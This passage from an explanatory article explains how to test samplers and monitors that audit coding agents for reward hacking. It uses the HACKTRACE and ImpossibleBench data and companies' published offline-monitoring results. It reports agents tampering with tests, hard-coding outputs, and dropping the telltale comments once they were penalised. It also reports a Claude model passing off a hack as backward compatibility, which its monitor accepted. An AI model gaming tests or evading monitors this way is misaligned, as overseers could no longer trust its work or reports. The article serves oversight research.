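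Counting distinct strategies also depends on people agreeing about where one ends and another begins. In *HACKTRACE*, a human annotator checked 305 trajectories and agreed with the dataset's labels 97.0% of the time on whether there was a shortcut, but only 78.5% on its exact category. Most of the category disagreements were between hard-coding and special cases, or between bypassing the evaluation and tampering with tests. Before counting strategies, a team should merge the categories that its readers can't tell apart.

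The most useful main result to report is the share of hidden strategies that reach a reader within the actual budget, averaged over draws. The median rank is a good second result because it shows whether a smaller budget would have been enough.

### The labelled data available

Two public collections provide enough labelled coding hacks for such tests.

| | *HACKTRACE* | *ImpossibleBench* |
|---|---|---|
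| Size | 173,561 trajectories, about 34,000 with a shortcut | 2,371 cheating transcripts and 2,300 from ordinary tasks, in its larger suite |
| Agents | Mainly one small model, at most three turns | Eight models, up to 50 turns |
| Kinds of shortcut | Tampered tests, hard-coded outputs, special cases, bypassed evaluation | Edited tests, special cases, altered comparisons, recorded state |
| Conditions | Instructions to pass "by any means necessary" | Impossible tasks, with instructions not to change the tests |
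| Source of labels | A language-model judge, and a rule for some negatives | Any pass on an impossible task |

The shortcuts in *HACKTRACE* are partly a product of its prompts. When the tests were read-only, the prompt told the agent that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. Removing that permission cut the shortcut rate from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000 trajectories. When the agent could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" from the prompt made little difference. The shortcut rate was 16.3% before the change and 19.5% after. The 4,000 trajectories from the read-only condition without the permission are particularly useful for testing an audit, because a judge examined every one and the prompt didn't invite the 37 shortcuts. Keeping only four of the 37 would lower the prevalence to 0.1%.

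Agents in *ImpossibleBench* disobeyed instructions by cheating, which is closer to what an audit looks for. The benchmark alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected value or by adding an assertion that conflicts with another. Agents were instructed to stop and report a flawed test, so a pass means the agent broke the rules. Some methods were inventive. GPT-5, for example, wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any string, so that one value could match two different strings.

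The type of cheating varied with the model. On the tasks with conflicting assertions, GPT-5 and o3 each used all four methods in more than 14% of their cheating transcripts, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests at least 79% of the time. If a team planted altered comparisons from GPT-5 among honest work by Claude, the sampler might find them by GPT-5's style. Planted and ordinary trajectories should therefore come from the same model. They should also come from the same version of the tasks, because the sampler could otherwise identify the planted ones by their contradictory tests.

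When hacks are rare, hacks mislabelled as honest matter more than honest trajectories mislabelled as hacks. *HACKTRACE* labels 36,661 trajectories as honest using a rule rather than individual judgement, and a sample of 901 of these contained five shortcuts. At that rate, 20,000 of them would contain about 110 unlabelled shortcuts, compared with 20 planted ones. The "honest" side of *ImpossibleBench* has the same problem. Its creators checked flagged transcripts from ordinary tasks by hand and found real cheating in most of them. A team using either collection should draw its background from individually judged trajectories and have people check whatever the sampler ranks highest.

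*HACKTRACE* also shows how a filter can hide a whole type of hack. At first, it sent the judge only trajectories that met conditions including a minimum solution length. A later check of 1,000 random trajectories from those left out found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing any solution, so the length filter had excluded them. When *HACKTRACE* had all 4,292 trajectories of this type judged, 95.5% were confirmed as shortcuts.

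The greatest weakness of these collections is that they contain few strategies. Together they cover about six, because tampered tests and special cases appear in both. Even if those six were a random selection and a sampler found them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 61% of such strategies. TRACE covers many more kinds of hack, but a language model wrote its trajectories.

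### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Planted trajectories often differ from the rest of the batch in ways unrelated to the hack, such as the prompt, the date or the tools. As a control, the team can plant an equal number of honest trajectories from the same source and check where they rank. If they rank as high as the hacks, the sampler is detecting the source rather than the hack.

Induced hacks may also be more blatant than those that survive training. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, *HACKTRACE* penalised the agent using a detector that scored the words in its code. By step 240, the detector's AUROC on the agent's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent was still taking shortcuts, but it had largely stopped writing comments in them, and 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. A sampler outside the reward would not push the agent to change its wording.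 But if training against a judge or monitor has already removed the telltale words, a sampler that relies on them will do worse on real hacks than on induced ones. A detector based on 22 features of the code's structure and literal values did not fail in the same way within 240 steps, so the effect depends on which features are used.

Agents can also give a plausible reason for a hack. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace two outdated setting names in Django's database code. To satisfy an altered test, it kept giving one of the old names priority and described this as backward compatibility. The monitor, another Claude model, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short, single-file problems but only 42% to 65% on tasks in large software projects, where excuses like this are easier to make.

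Test collections may also contain only hacks that worked. Every labelled cheat in *ImpossibleBench* passed, but an agent just discovering a strategy may fail most of the time. In *HACKTRACE*, on problems with editable tests, monitors trained to recognise successful exploits had AUROCs of only 0.13–0.65 at recognising shortcut attempts in general, because they ranked failed attempts below honest work. Training the same kinds of monitor on attempts raised the AUROCs to 0.95–0.998. A held-out test should therefore include failed attempts and report them separately.

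Short trajectories also make the test easier. Those in *HACKTRACE* have at most three turns, so a tampered test takes up much of the record, whereas the forged log in the invented example is one action in 50.

Better test material can come from the team's own training runs. The team can train a copy of the agent with a deliberate flaw in the judge and collect trajectories from the early checkpoints, when the agent still rarely exploits the flaw. To test the sampler on behaviour that arose naturally, the team can also use strategies first revealed by users, an incident or a random read. For each one, it restores the reviewed set and settings from before the discovery, then runs the sampler on old batches that contained the strategy. Strategies that the sampler itself discovered should not count, because they would make it look better than it is.

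### What companies publish about their monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI run a related test on the offline monitoring of their internal agents. In offline monitoring, a separate model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted, and people examine what the model flags. The companies construct transcripts of harmful actions, called synthetic attacks, and check whether the model flags them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the published results don't let outsiders judge how well the whole process works.

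Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a second filter keeps 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. Anthropic could accurately report a 90% detection rate even though reviewers would escalate only about 43% of attacks.

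The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real failure of this kind. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful content and the logging, so flagged traffic never reached review. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 problems, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. If employees report ten of the obvious ones and the monitor catches all 20 but none of the subtle ones, it has flagged every reported problem but only 20% of the total.

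Alert counts don't show how much misbehaviour a monitor misses. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate testing by its own staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. These figures could come from an excellent monitor watching well-behaved agents, or from a monitor that misses most subtle misbehaviour.

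GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks them to make the attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures mean little if the attacks are unrealistic. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. That improves coverage but doesn't show how many attacks reach a human reviewer.

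Auditors can also check whether a search finds incidents they already know about. In an account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its first review missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company noticed them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence. A search that catches only 47% of incidents is compatible with that result, and the company designed the scan after learning about all four.

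### A checklist for judging another team's audit

The clearest sign that a sampler has failed is that it does no better than random reading at finding held-out strategies with the same number of reads. In the invented example at 0.1% prevalence, random reading would succeed in about 15 of 80 draws. A sampler with 15 successes has added nothing, and it would need about 22 for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. The table lists what else to ask for.

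| Evidence to ask for | Result that counts against the audit |
|---|---|
| A record of what the team removed before each held-out test | Examples of the strategy, or settings tuned on them, remained |
| Success rates at the real reading budget, for several prevalences | The team tested only at 1% or above but claims to find rarer strategies |
| Separate results for each strategy | One strategy never reached a reader in any draw |
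| The ranks of honest decoys from the same source | The decoys rank as high as the hacks |
| Rewound tests on strategies that came to light by other means | The sampler would have missed most of them |
| The share of planted trajectories that reach a person, and the share that the person recognises | Most disappear after the first flag, or readers pass them as harmless |
| A random sample of what the filters discarded | It contains a kind of hack that is missing from the selected trajectories |
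| The share of runs that the audit covers, by type | Whole types of run never enter the batch |
| The delay between planting and discovery | A fast-growing hack could become dominant in that time |
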